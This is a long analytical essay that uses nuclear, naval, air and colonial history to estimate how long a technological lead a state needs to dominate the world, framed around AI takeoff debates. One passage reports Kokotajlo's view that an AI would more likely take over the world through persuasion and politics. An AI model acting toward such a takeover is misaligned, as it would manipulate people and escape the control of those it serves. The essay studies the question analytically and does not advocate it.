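The history of the air force supports the point about demobilisation. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) dates the decision to develop a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, almost two and a half years after the first test. The government was reorganising its armed forces until then, and tight budgets slowed the work afterwards. In 1946 most of the heavy bomber units lacked men, and only one group, the 509th, could carry atomic bombs.

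Official production figures allow only a rough estimate of how many more bombs a full effort would have produced. The United States had built 179 bombs by June 1949, so its plants had made enough uranium and plutonium for about 45 bombs a year since the summer of 1945. At that rate, it could have had up to 90 bombs after two years if it had solved its early parts shortages at once. The number would have been lower because some of the bombs built in 1948 and 1949 had cores that used scarce plutonium more efficiently, but running the plants harder would have raised it.

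We can make a more optimistic estimate by assuming that the whole programme had run two years earlier, with the decision of late 1947 made in late 1945.

| Years after the first test | Actual stockpile | Stockpile if the programme had run two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 170 |
| 4 | 170 | 438 |
| 6 | 438 | 1,169 |
| 10 | 2,422 | 5,543 |

This probably goes too far for the first few years, because money could not have bought every improvement two years sooner. Engineers still had to invent, test and manufacture the more efficient designs that entered production in 1949. Plausible totals are 50 to 150 bombs after two years and 200 to 450 after four. To have 123 bombs after two years, the United States would have had to build about five a month from the start. It built 10 a month in the year to June 1949, so five a month was not obviously out of reach.

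Keeping enough aircraft and troops would also have been expensive. In 1949 the Munitions Board, which planned industrial mobilisation, examined a plan for the first two years of a war starting that July. It found that the plan needed more factories, copper and aluminium than the armed forces could expect to get, and would be short of 270,000 people after one year and 4.2 million after two. The United States had already demobilised by then. If it had kept its wartime forces, it would have started with far more trained people and aircraft, but would have had to pay for them through four years without a war.

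The lower standard of victory that some readers suggested was already American policy. According to Condit, the government told planners in late 1948 that they did not have to force an unconditional surrender or occupy the Soviet Union. But even this standard would have taken a long time to meet. Offtackle's planners expected to return to Western Europe only about two years into the war, when they would have 41 American divisions.

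### Leads of two, four, six and ten years

A two-year lead would not have been enough to force a Soviet surrender. In July 1947 the United States had about 13 bombs, very few aircraft to carry them and no approved joint war plan. A full wartime effort might have given it 123 bombs by then, the minimum the air force wanted. But Harmon's committee did not expect a surrender even if 133 bombs all reached their targets. A few bombs might have wrecked the Soviet nuclear programme, but American planners would have had to find its laboratories and factories, and in 1950 they still lacked good target information for half the places on their list.

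It is harder to say whether a four-year lead is enough. If the leader had to win before its rival's first test, the United States clearly did not have enough time, since its force was barely ready when the monopoly ended. But the Soviet Union also needed time to build an arsenal. LeMay expected it to be able to drop 45 to 90 bombs on the United States by mid-1952, nearly three years after its first test, and he thought American superiority would last until then.

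On that view, the United States had about seven years with its four-year lead, from its first test in 1945 to the middle of 1952. Building a force that LeMay thought could win took nearly five of those years, and returning to Western Europe would have taken about two more, leaving almost no time to finish the war. By the same reckoning, the United States would have had five years with a two-year lead, which would have left no time to fight, and nine years with a six-year lead.

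This is a rough calculation. American bombing would have slowed the Soviet nuclear programme, but Soviet forces might have used their first few bombs against the air bases in Britain. A four-year lead was marginal at best with the effort the United States actually made. With full production from 1945, it might have been ready a year or two sooner, and four years would then look adequate for defeating the Soviet Union in a long war.

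A six-year lead would have been considerably safer. By June 1951 the stockpile had grown to 438 bombs, and the average bomb had the energy of about 80,000 tons of TNT, up from 25,000 two years before. Because the area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy, the average bomb could destroy a little more than twice the area it could in 1949. The stockpile as a whole could destroy between five and six times as much as in 1949, if the bombers reached their targets.

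Ten years is probably too high an estimate of how long the United States would have needed to build a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union. In June 1955, by the Department of Energy's count, the United States had 2,422 bombs with nearly 700 times the total energy of the 1949 stockpile. That was 18 times as many bombs as Trojan required, and many were far more powerful. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb, it could hardly have survived an attack on that scale as an industrial power. But bombs alone would not have let the United States rule the rest of the world.

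## How rivals close the gap

How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up, which the leader doesn't choose. Christiano's estimate assumes a four-year lead, but the United States had four years only because the Soviet Union needed that long to build a bomb. In 1945, informed Americans expected the Soviets to need anywhere from two to twenty years.

### Ways of catching up

A rival benefits as soon as it learns that a new weapon works, because it can then spend money on the problem with some confidence. Stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect, show how valuable this knowledge can be. The distance at which radar detects an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal. Halving the cross-section shortens that distance by only 16%, and shortening it by 90% takes a ten-thousandfold reduction. In the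 early 1970s most designers thought the problem wasn't worth much effort. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis by a US Air Force officer, quotes an engineer on the first stealth fighter as saying that secrecy kept adversaries from learning that anyone had solved the problem.

Spies can also tell a rival how the weapon works, and a captured specimen lets the rival's engineers copy the parts. Soviet engineers took apart an American B-29 that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 and built their own version, the Tu-4. Sometimes a rival can buy what it needs. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them for the MiG-15, a fighter that fought American jets over Korea. But a country that relies on copying may struggle to produce the next design itself. Brow cites a 1985 report in which the CIA expected the Soviet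 Union to keep depending on Western technology for many years, partly because its rigid bureaucracy gave people little reason to innovate.

A rival can also use countermeasures, which make the weapon less useful without matching it. The Soviet Union never built a stealth fleet, but it spent heavily on radars and anti-aircraft missiles. Countermeasures offered it much less protection from atomic bombs, because most bombers would probably have got through, and saving a few large cities would have helped little if most were destroyed. The Soviet army's ability to overrun Western Europe was a better deterrent, but Stalin still wanted a bomb.

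### The Soviet project

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear fission before the war. In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything striking them. That autumn Igor Kurchatov, who later ran the bomb project, said that a bomb was possible. He greatly underestimated its cost, which he put at about that of the country's largest hydroelectric plant.

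Historians differ on how strong Soviet nuclear physics was. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg (2001) rates the equipment at Leningrad's Radium Institute as possibly the best in Europe. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books calls the field "not very strong" and describes Soviet physicists struggling to keep up with Western discoveries.

The German invasion of 1941 stopped the research, because most physicists moved to other war work. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin asking for a nuclear programme. He had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. Soviet intelligence had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee judged that a bomb was feasible. Stalin decided to go ahead while the German army was still advancing, and Kurchatov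 took charge in October 1942.

Progress was slow for the next three years. The project had no special priority and very little uranium, and Kurchatov could not show the intelligence reports to his colleagues. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for. Shamberg describes hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories working on the bomb. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, the programme employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, including construction workers, many of whom were prisoners.

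The Soviet project remained about four years behind the American one at each main stage:

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First large reactor for making plutonium | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 9 months |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took a little over two and a half years to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test. The Soviet Union had stolen information and knew that a bomb would work, but it was much poorer and had been devastated by the war. By the end of 1946, it was on course to test a bomb in 1949 if it could match the American pace.

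Uranium was the main bottleneck. A reactor like the first American one needed far more than Kurchatov had. General Groves had secretly tried to corner the supply, and the organisation he used controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, thinks this significantly hampered the Soviet project. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful. Few people had looked for it before the war, when it was mainly used as a yellow pigment. The Soviet Union got its first large supplies from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, then found deposits in Central Asia and sent prisoners to mine them.

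### How much time the spies saved

For a couple of years, most of what Moscow knew about the Manhattan Project came from Britain, according to an account published by the Nuclear Museum. By January 1945 the Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that June. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) describes another spy, Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

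In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov wrote that the material let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. His colleagues still had to check Fuchs's description themselves, because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

Holloway believes that espionage saved the Soviet Union months or even years. Burr (2009), editor of a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, cites Holloway's book for an estimate of "a year or two". By that estimate, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies, and the American lead would have been five or six years. The delay would have made a large difference, since the American stockpile more than doubled in the two years after June 1949.

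The uranium shortage makes this estimate less certain. A bomb design saves time only if the project is waiting for one, and the Soviet Union had no large reactor to make plutonium until the middle of 1948. Fuchs's description therefore could not have brought the test forward by itself. The spies probably saved more time by telling Kurchatov early which kind of reactor and bomb to build. He could also read the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945.

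The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because Soviet scientists had almost no useful intelligence about it. Fuchs had reported on one American meeting, but the ideas discussed there were misleading. The first Soviet test came nine months after the first American one, which Brow treats as further evidence of what espionage could do, but the Soviet bomb worked on a different principle. One similar to the American design took three years. The Soviet Union therefore closed this gap faster than the atomic bomb gap, with much less help from spies, although by then it had a nuclear industry and experienced scientists.

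### American forecasts

Gordin collected American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The table compares some of them, and two official estimates described by Burr, with the actual date, August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950–1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
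| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | End of 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years late |
| Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | July 1949 | Probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years late |

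Less than two months before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest it could have one (*Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, 1949). On 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, CIA analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. They had not considered reports from the agency's own agents that East Germany was producing purified calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal.

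People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and how hard the factories had been to build, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them capable of solving the scientific problems. Gordin points out that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet project, but he did not expect Stalin to sacrifice so much of the civilian economy to overcome these obstacles. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

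Forecasters were often vague about which Soviet nuclear milestone they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or an arsenal able to attack the United States. The armed services also had interests at stake. The air force, which would carry the American bombs, expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb soon, while the navy expected it to take longer.

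After 1949 American officials made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet arsenal. In April 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* put the likely stockpile at 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953.

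A slower Soviet build-up makes a four-year lead look somewhat better. LeMay expected a serious Soviet threat by mid-1952, which would have left the United States barely enough time to win a war. If the Soviet arsenal was still small in 1953, the United States had at least another year.

The gap between the arsenals also grew after the first Soviet test. Brow lists 354 strategic warheads for the Soviet Union in 1960 and 3,127 for the United States. The American stockpile passed 354 between mid-1950 and mid-1951, so by this rough measure the Soviet Union was nine or ten years behind.

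### Radar, the atomic bomb and stealth

Brow wanted to know how long a military advantage from new technology usually lasts. He compared three cases:

| Technology | Who had the advantage | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain over Germany | About nine months in 1940 | Germany organised its own radars into an air defence system |
| Atomic bomb | United States over the Soviet Union | Less than five years, 1945–1949 | The first Soviet test |
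| Stealth aircraft | United States over all rivals | Nearly twenty years, 1984–2002 | China and Russia developed defences to keep American forces at a distance |

In each case he examined the political setting, scientific and industrial capacity, security (how well a country kept its secrets) and "systemic integration" (how well it fitted the technology into its forces and strategy). He measured capacity with an index of a country's share of world military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. On this index, Germany scored 0.171 and Britain 0.094 in 1940.

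Germany also had better radars, which were more accurate and used much shorter wavelengths than Chain Home, the line of British stations that watched for bombers. But Britain had a clear purpose, to prevent a repeat of the air raids of the First World War. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding linked the radar stations to control rooms that told fighter pilots where to go, so the pilots did not have to patrol all day. The Germans had detected the British signals before the war, but the general in charge could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar.

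The United States combined stealth aircraft with guided bombs. During the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117 stealth fighters flew 2% of the attack sorties and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets. The collapse of the Soviet Union that year also removed the rival best able to respond.

Brow concludes that integration into strategy mattered most, followed by an unstable political setting. He treats industrial capacity as a prerequisite for competing and thinks secrecy adds only a little time. But secrecy matters more in his own cases. He writes that it guaranteed the American advantage in stealth until 1991, and that spies considerably shortened the Soviet bomb project. He also finds that integration had little effect on the outcome of the atomic case.

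Three cases are too few to rank four variables. If each variable added a fixed amount of time for every point a country scored on it, many different sets of weights would fit all three results exactly. The length of each advantage is also debatable. Historians usually date the Battle of Britain from July to October 1940, less than four months. Brow ends the stealth advantage in 2002 because a think tank published its first public papers on the new defences that year, and the United States never tested stealth against the Soviet Union in combat. He ends the atomic advantage at the first Soviet test, when the Soviet Union still had no arsenal.

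Germany was ahead of Britain in radar technology in 1940 but still lost the Battle of Britain, the battle in which radar mattered most. This suggests that a technological lead depends on more than who has the better device.

### Who is able to follow

Brow drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory of how military innovations spread. Horowitz argues that whether a state can adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces have to reorganise to use it. An expensive weapon spreads mainly to rich states, or to states willing to make great sacrifices. If a weapon is cheap but requires new habits and a new command structure, a rich state with rigid armed forces may adopt it late.

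By these standards, atomic bombs were very expensive but required little reorganisation. A government could even keep them outside its normal military command. The American lead therefore depended largely on how much the Soviet Union was willing to spend, which Groves misjudged. Germany had the opposite problem with radar, because it had the money and the equipment but had not organised its air defence around the technology.

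In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying has become much harder since the nineteenth century. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that engineers keep running into problems that aren't covered in any blueprint. They solve these with decades of experience, much of it never written down, so spies can't steal it. A country with a strong civilian industry could once use the same skills to build warships, but experience with cars or electronics helps much less with a stealth fighter.

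Gilli and Gilli mainly compare Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, a revolutionary British battleship, with China's attempt to match the American F-22. *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, but they describe China as still struggling to match the American aircraft despite extensive spying.

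On Horowitz's account, a rich and determined rival should catch up fairly quickly if its armed forces can adapt. Gilli and Gilli would expect a long delay even then, because money can't quickly buy experience. The Soviet bomb fits Horowitz's account better, since a poor country caught up in four years by giving the project priority over almost everything else. It also helped that the bomb's basic physics was widely known and its design was much simpler than a modern fighter's.

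Stealth aircraft fit Gilli and Gilli's argument better, but the long American lead doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have failed to build them, because it had chosen to invest in air defence instead. Countermeasures can also shorten a lead when rivals are slow to copy the technology. China's first stealth fighter entered service more than thirty years after America's, but by Brow's reckoning the general American advantage had ended 15 years before that.

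### Advancing slowly to stay ahead

If rivals copy what they see, a leader may benefit from showing them less. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Blanken and Lepore, 2011) models a competition in which each state can introduce a new weapon, match its rivals' technology or drop out. A state can use any technology it already has, not just its best. In the model, a state with a large lead should sometimes withhold a new weapon and release it only when doing so would defeat its rivals' efforts to catch up.

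Suppose the leader has an old design and a secret better one, and a rival needs five years to copy whatever is in service. If the leader introduces the better design at once, the rival matches it in year five. If the leader instead waits until the rival has copied the old design before introducing the better one, the rival needs until year ten to match it. A rival that expects this may decide not to compete.

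Blanken and Lepore based the model on "plunging", an idea of Admiral Jackie Fisher, who headed the Royal Navy when it built *Dreadnought*. Fisher wanted to wait until a rival's ships were too far along to change, then build one that was 50% better. He expected Britain, with more money and faster shipyards, to finish its ship as soon as the rival did. *Dreadnought* took little more than a year to build. But it also made Britain's older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone else, so Germany could start the new race less far behind.

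The strategy therefore works only under fairly strict conditions. The leader must be far enough ahead to be safe with its older weapons, keep the new ones secret, and be able to produce them quickly when it needs them. If the rival is working on a better design of its own instead of copying, waiting gives it time to take the lead. Blanken's *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (2017) recommends a similar approach for American military research, to discourage dangerous rivals from emerging.

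Holding back its best weapon makes a state's lead last longer, but the state gets little use out of the weapon in the meantime. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals would have to build its arsenal in secret. Suppose this takes five years, and a rival needs four years to build its own weapon once it has seen the leader's. If the leader reveals its first weapon immediately, the rival will have one a year before the leader's arsenal is ready. If the leader can hide the weapon for two years, its arsenal will be ready a year before the rival has a weapon.

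The United States revealed its atomic bomb by using it on Hiroshima, within a month of the first test. It could not have kept the weapon secret from Stalin, because Soviet spies were already at Los Alamos. But although Stalin had known about the American project since 1942, he made his own a top priority only after Hiroshima. If the United States had tested the bomb and never dropped it, he might have waited longer.

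## Past wars between technologically unequal sides

Christiano thought that a state would need a much longer lead in any other technology than in the atomic bomb. Kokotajlo estimated the necessary lead in the industrial era at about thirty years, based mostly on evidence from fleets, air forces and colonial wars. No state has ever been thirty years ahead of all the others, so history can test his estimate only indirectly, through wars in which one side was well ahead of a particular enemy.

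### The thirty-year claim

Kokotajlo argued that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have taken over the entire world of thirty years earlier. On a scale like that of chess ratings, he put such a state at least 400 points above that earlier world, which means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the whole world of 1910. He said he was no historian but felt fairly confident.

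One state is normally weaker than all the others of its time combined, so his ratings imply that thirty years of technological progress adds a great deal of strength. Suppose Germany in 1939 was 400 points below the rest of the world. To be 400 points above the world of 1910, it must have gained 800 points from 29 years of progress, or nearly 28 a year. At that rate, a four-year lead would have raised its chance of beating the rest of the world from 9% to 16%, and a lead of fourteen and a half years would have made the odds even.

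Kokotajlo wrote that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that their replacements were obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones combined. He also wrote that in a dogfight against planes thirty years older, only ammunition would limit the newer side, and that small advanced countries regularly beat much larger empires. He thought any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

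Wars in which both sides had the same new weapons are little help in judging how long a lead a state would need to dominate its rivals. Machine guns helped defenders and tanks later helped attackers, whichever army had them. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) describes how the political scientist Stephen Biddle separates theories about whether weapons favor attackers or defenders from theories about one side's edge over its opponent. Only that edge matters here, and measuring it in years requires knowing when each state adopted each weapon. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816–2023* collects information of this kind.

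In 2020 Kokotajlo also described what a twenty-year lead might look like by listing weapons he expected by about 2040, including rifles that aim themselves, swarms of small exploding drones, and balloons that drop guided bombs. He thought the most important advance would be in finding the enemy and coordinating one's own forces, and that the side without it would fire missiles at places its enemy had already left. He believed such a lead might let even a small group take over the world, as the Spanish conquistadors had taken over empires, though he thought an AI was much more likely to do it through persuasion and politics.

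He also thought a twenty-year lead meant far more in 2020 than in 1500, and probably more than in 1900. One reader replied that it would mean less in 2020 than in 1900 if technological progress had slowed. They disagreed about how fast weapons improve, which also determines how many enemies a given lead can offset.

### Quality against numbers

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two laws for how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of two forces, and *a* and *b* the effectiveness of each side's average soldier.

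The linear law describes soldiers who fight one against one, as with swords in a narrow pass. The larger army can't use its extra soldiers all at once, so they only replace the fallen. The two sides are evenly matched when *aA* = *bB*, so a force outnumbered three to one needs weapons three times as effective. The law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more people to hit.

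The square law describes aimed fire, where every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². A force outnumbered three to one now needs weapons nine times as effective to match its enemy, because the enemy fires three times as many shots and spreads the return fire over three times as many people.

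If the effectiveness of weapons doubles every *d* years, a side that needs ones *r* times as effective needs a lead of *d* × log₂(*r*) years just to have an even chance.

| Outnumbered by | Law | Effectiveness needed | Lead if effectiveness doubles every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | Linear | 2 times | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2 to 1 | Square | 4 times | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
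| 3 to 1 | Linear | 3 times | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years |
| 3 to 1 | Square | 9 times | 16 years | 32 years | 63 years |
| 10 to 1 | Linear | 10 times | 17 years | 33 years | 66 years |
| 10 to 1 | Square | 100 times | 33 years | 66 years | 133 years |

A state with a quarter of the world's forces is outnumbered three to one by the rest. For a thirty-year lead to be enough, its weapons must double in effectiveness at least every 19 years under the linear law, or every nine and a half under the square law. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore plausible for a very large state in a period of rapid progress, but much less so for a state with a tenth of the world's forces.

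A four-year lead would achieve little at these speeds. If weapons double in effectiveness every ten years, four years make them 32% better, which makes up for being outnumbered 1.3 to 1 under the linear law and 1.15 to 1 under the square law. The atomic bomb let one B-29 do the damage of 210 carrying conventional bombs. That makes up for being outnumbered 210 to 1 under the linear law and more than 14 to 1 under the square law, for as long as the bombs last. This supports Christiano's view that a state with the bomb needed an unusually short lead to dominate.

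The square law also gives a strong reason to fight enemies one at a time. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 3,000 who come in three separate groups of 1,000. Each fight reduces *aA*² by *b* × 1,000², so the smaller force needs weapons only three times as effective to survive all three fights, instead of the nine times it would need if the groups attacked together. A state trying to dominate the world could therefore succeed with a much shorter lead if its rivals did not unite.

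Real battles fit neither law well. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel showed that the square law could reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily record of Japanese losses to check it against. Later analysts tried the laws on daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and no version fitted particularly well. Soldiers hide, retreat, run out of ammunition and wait for orders, and most of them aren't shooting at any given moment.

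It can also be hard to decide whose weapons were better. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026), a study for the London think tank RUSI, discusses Operation Goodwood, a British-led attack in Normandy in July 1944. Some historians think the German ground troops had better weapons, but Biddle concluded that they had no technical edge to offset the Allies' artillery, tanks and aircraft. The Allies also had far more troops and dropped the equivalent of eight kilotons of explosives, about half the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but the attack fell short of its aims. The Allies lost up to 400 tanks, perhaps 140 of them beyond repair, while the Germans lost about 77. An army study from 1952 found that firing first had been critical in the tank battles, and this favoured defenders with small, well-hidden guns.

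### European conquest and the price of guns

Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe by 1800. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), the economic historian Philip Hoffman asked how much of this they owed to better and cheaper weapons. He compared the prices of guns in England and France with the costs of the labour, metal, wood and capital that went into them. If a gun's price fell faster than those costs, gunmakers must have been getting more out of the same resources.

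By this measure, productivity in making guns grew by 0.6% to 1.4% a year in four of his five series, some of which cover more than 300 years. French muskets were the exception, at 0.1%, which was about the most that large pre-industrial industries usually achieved. Growth was even faster just after a weapon first appeared. The price of early handguns in Frankfurt implies growth of 3% a year between 1399 and 1431, as metalworkers learned to cast them with less copper.

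These figures leave out most improvements in how well the guns worked. Hoffman estimated that the average French infantryman fired 0.2 successful shots a minute in the early seventeenth century and two a minute by 1750. The flintlock, a more reliable firing mechanism, accounted for only about 13% of the gain. The rest came from ramrods, paper cartridges and bayonets. Bayonets let armies do without pikemen, so every infantryman could carry a gun.

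A tenfold increase in 150 years means doubling about every 45 years. At that rate, a thirty-year lead made an army 1.6 times as effective, enough to offset being outnumbered 1.6 to 1 under the linear law and less than 1.3 to 1 under the square law. That advantage was too small to conquer the world. Kokotajlo conceded in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that thirty years was plausibly too short a lead for much of human history.

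Europe's advantage over Asia had built up over a longer time. In 1572 Venetian founders judged that Ottoman cannons captured at the battle of Lepanto were not worth reusing, so they melted them down and added better metal. Around 1620 a musket cost three to nine times as much in China as in England or France, relative to food. Hoffman warns that there are too few Chinese prices to draw firm conclusions, but the trade in experts is also consistent with a European lead. Europeans sold their skills as gunmakers and officers all over Asia, and Chinese emperors had Jesuit missionaries help design their artillery.

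Hoffman does not think weapons alone explain the conquests. In the Americas, European diseases were a major cause. Elsewhere, Europeans also had better finances, training and ship design, and their opponents were often divided. In India, guns had only a limited effect at first because fast cavalry did much of the fighting. A large advantage in weapons did not win every battle either. Tollast and Watling recall that in 1879 about 15,000 Zulus, most of them with spears, defeated some 1,800 British troops with rifles and artillery at Isandlwana. The Zulu kingdom still lost the war within six months.

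To explain why Europe pulled ahead, Hoffman treats war between its rulers as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to take part, plus *c*₁ or *c*₂ for each unit of force, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total force. If *c*₁ is the lower cost, the weaker ruler fights only when

*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

In a model of war between two rulers, both will fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost of fighting, assuming they pay the same for each unit of force. If one pays three times as much as the other, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost. When both fight, their total force is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *P* is the value of the prize and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each ruler pays per unit of force. Evenly matched rulers with low costs and a valuable prize therefore fight often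 and spend heavily. In the model, rulers also learn to make better weapons by spending on war, so a ruler with no serious rival, who has little reason to fight, learns little. This happened in Japan after its unification around 1600.

European rulers were evenly matched, fought constantly and copied one another. That gave them a growing lead over the rest of the world, but also kept any of them from getting far ahead of the others.

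Prussia came closer than most nineteenth-century states to dominating its rivals through a technological lead. It adopted a breech-loading rifle in 1841, and in 1866 Austrian soldiers still had muzzle-loaders, which fired much more slowly and were hard to load lying down. Prussia won that war in seven weeks. At the main battle, Königgrätz, it lost about 9,000 men, while Austria and its ally Saxony lost about 44,000, half of them as prisoners. Four years later France had a better rifle than Prussia but lost to it, partly because Prussia had better artillery and organisation. A 25-year lead in one weapon helped Prussia considerably in 1866, though it used its victory to dominate Germany, not Europe.

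### Warships and aircraft

Naval technology changed very quickly in the nineteenth century, as Kokotajlo said. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in an afternoon while the ships' shots bounced off its armour. The next morning the Union ironclad *Monitor* fought it to a draw. In Europe, France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a better one the following year. Wooden fleets were obsolete by then, but no navy was far enough ahead to benefit for long.

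HMS *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its turbine engines made it faster. But it could not have defeated all the older battleships combined. It carried about 80 shells for each heavy gun, or 800 in total. At Jutland in 1916, the largest battle between dreadnoughts, about 3% of heavy shells hit. At that rate, *Dreadnought* would have scored about 24 hits before running out of ammunition. The German battlecruiser *Seydlitz* took more than twenty heavy hits at Jutland and returned to port. Older ships were easier to sink, but 24 hits would not have sunk more than a few.

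Britain had dreadnoughts for a little under three years before Germany did, but for the first eighteen months it had only one. When the first German dreadnought entered service in October 1909, Britain had seven, counting battlecruisers. By August 1914 it had 29 to Germany's 17. Like the United States after 1945, Britain spent most of its monopoly with too few of the new weapons to achieve much.

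Admiral Fisher more than once suggested attacking the German fleet in harbour before it grew larger, and King Edward VII reportedly told him he must be mad. The attack might have worked, but it would have left the German army untouched, so even a decisive lead at sea would not have let Britain dominate Germany.

Kokotajlo's claim about aircraft is stronger. Tollast and Watling use the word "overmatch" for a gap so large that one side should win almost every direct fight. They think Russian Su-35 fighters with good pilots and tactics could stop slightly better American F-16Vs from carrying out their missions. But the Su-35 would struggle to detect the F-22, a stealth fighter, and a less skilled American pilot would probably win. Small improvements may therefore matter little until they add up to an advantage too large for skill to overcome.

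Ammunition still matters in a war against the whole world. An F-22 normally carries eight air-to-air missiles. If every missile hit, destroying 5,000 older planes would take 625 flights, and the enemy could attack the F-22s' airfields in the meantime. In 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's large, modern air force on the ground.

### The Gulf War

People often cite the 1991 war against Iraq as proof of what better technology can do. *The Victor*, a US Air Force history (Jamieson 2015), reports that the United States and 38 other nations bombed Iraqi forces for less than a month and a half and then drove them out of Kuwait in four days. By Biddle's figures, the coalition lost about 240 of its about 795,000 troops to the enemy, or one in 3,300.

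In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle again attributed these low losses to an interaction between technology and skill, whereas most explanations emphasised either the coalition's technology or the weakness of the Iraqi army. The Iraqi Republican Guard fought back, but many of its crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles showed American gunners where to aim and did not stop their shells. The Guard also posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. American tanks had heat-sensitive sights that worked through smoke and blowing sand, so they could hit these exposed targets about as well as on a practice range.

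If Biddle is right, the same weapons would have achieved much less against a well-trained army. He supported this with computer simulations of altered versions of the fighting. Simulating one kind of battle can't establish the claim for a whole war, but his argument does explain why Iraqi units that resisted did so little damage. The Dupuy Institute has published a similar but stronger argument that better training was the main reason for the size of the victory.

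The Chinese armed forces took a different lesson from the Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), their documents mention the quality of soldiers but put more emphasis on coordinating different services and on a technological revolution in warfare. In the article's view, this emphasis is a mistake, for the same reasons Biddle gives.

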